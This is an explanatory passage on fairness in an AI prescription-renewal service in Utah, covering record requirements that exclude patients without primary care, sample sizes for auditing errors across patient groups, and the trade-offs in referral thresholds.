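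Stricter information requirements can also exclude people. The state considered letting Doctronic renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. But about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many of them may have no record to retrieve. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why any patient declines. This keeps the service open to patients without records, but it means less-informed decisions for people who may already get the least care.

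To find such differences, a hospital or regulator has to compare escalations, waiting times and errors between groups. A random sample is usually too small. If doctors audit 100 renewals a month and a group makes up 5% of patients, the sample will include only about five of its cases. If they audited 60 cases from that group and found no errors, they could at least conclude that its error rate is probably below 5%.

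If one group of patients waits longer because the AI refers them to a doctor more often, raising the referral threshold for that group would shorten the wait, but doctors would check fewer of their cases. It's usually fairer to keep the threshold and give those patients faster access to a doctor, then find out what information the AI lacks about them.
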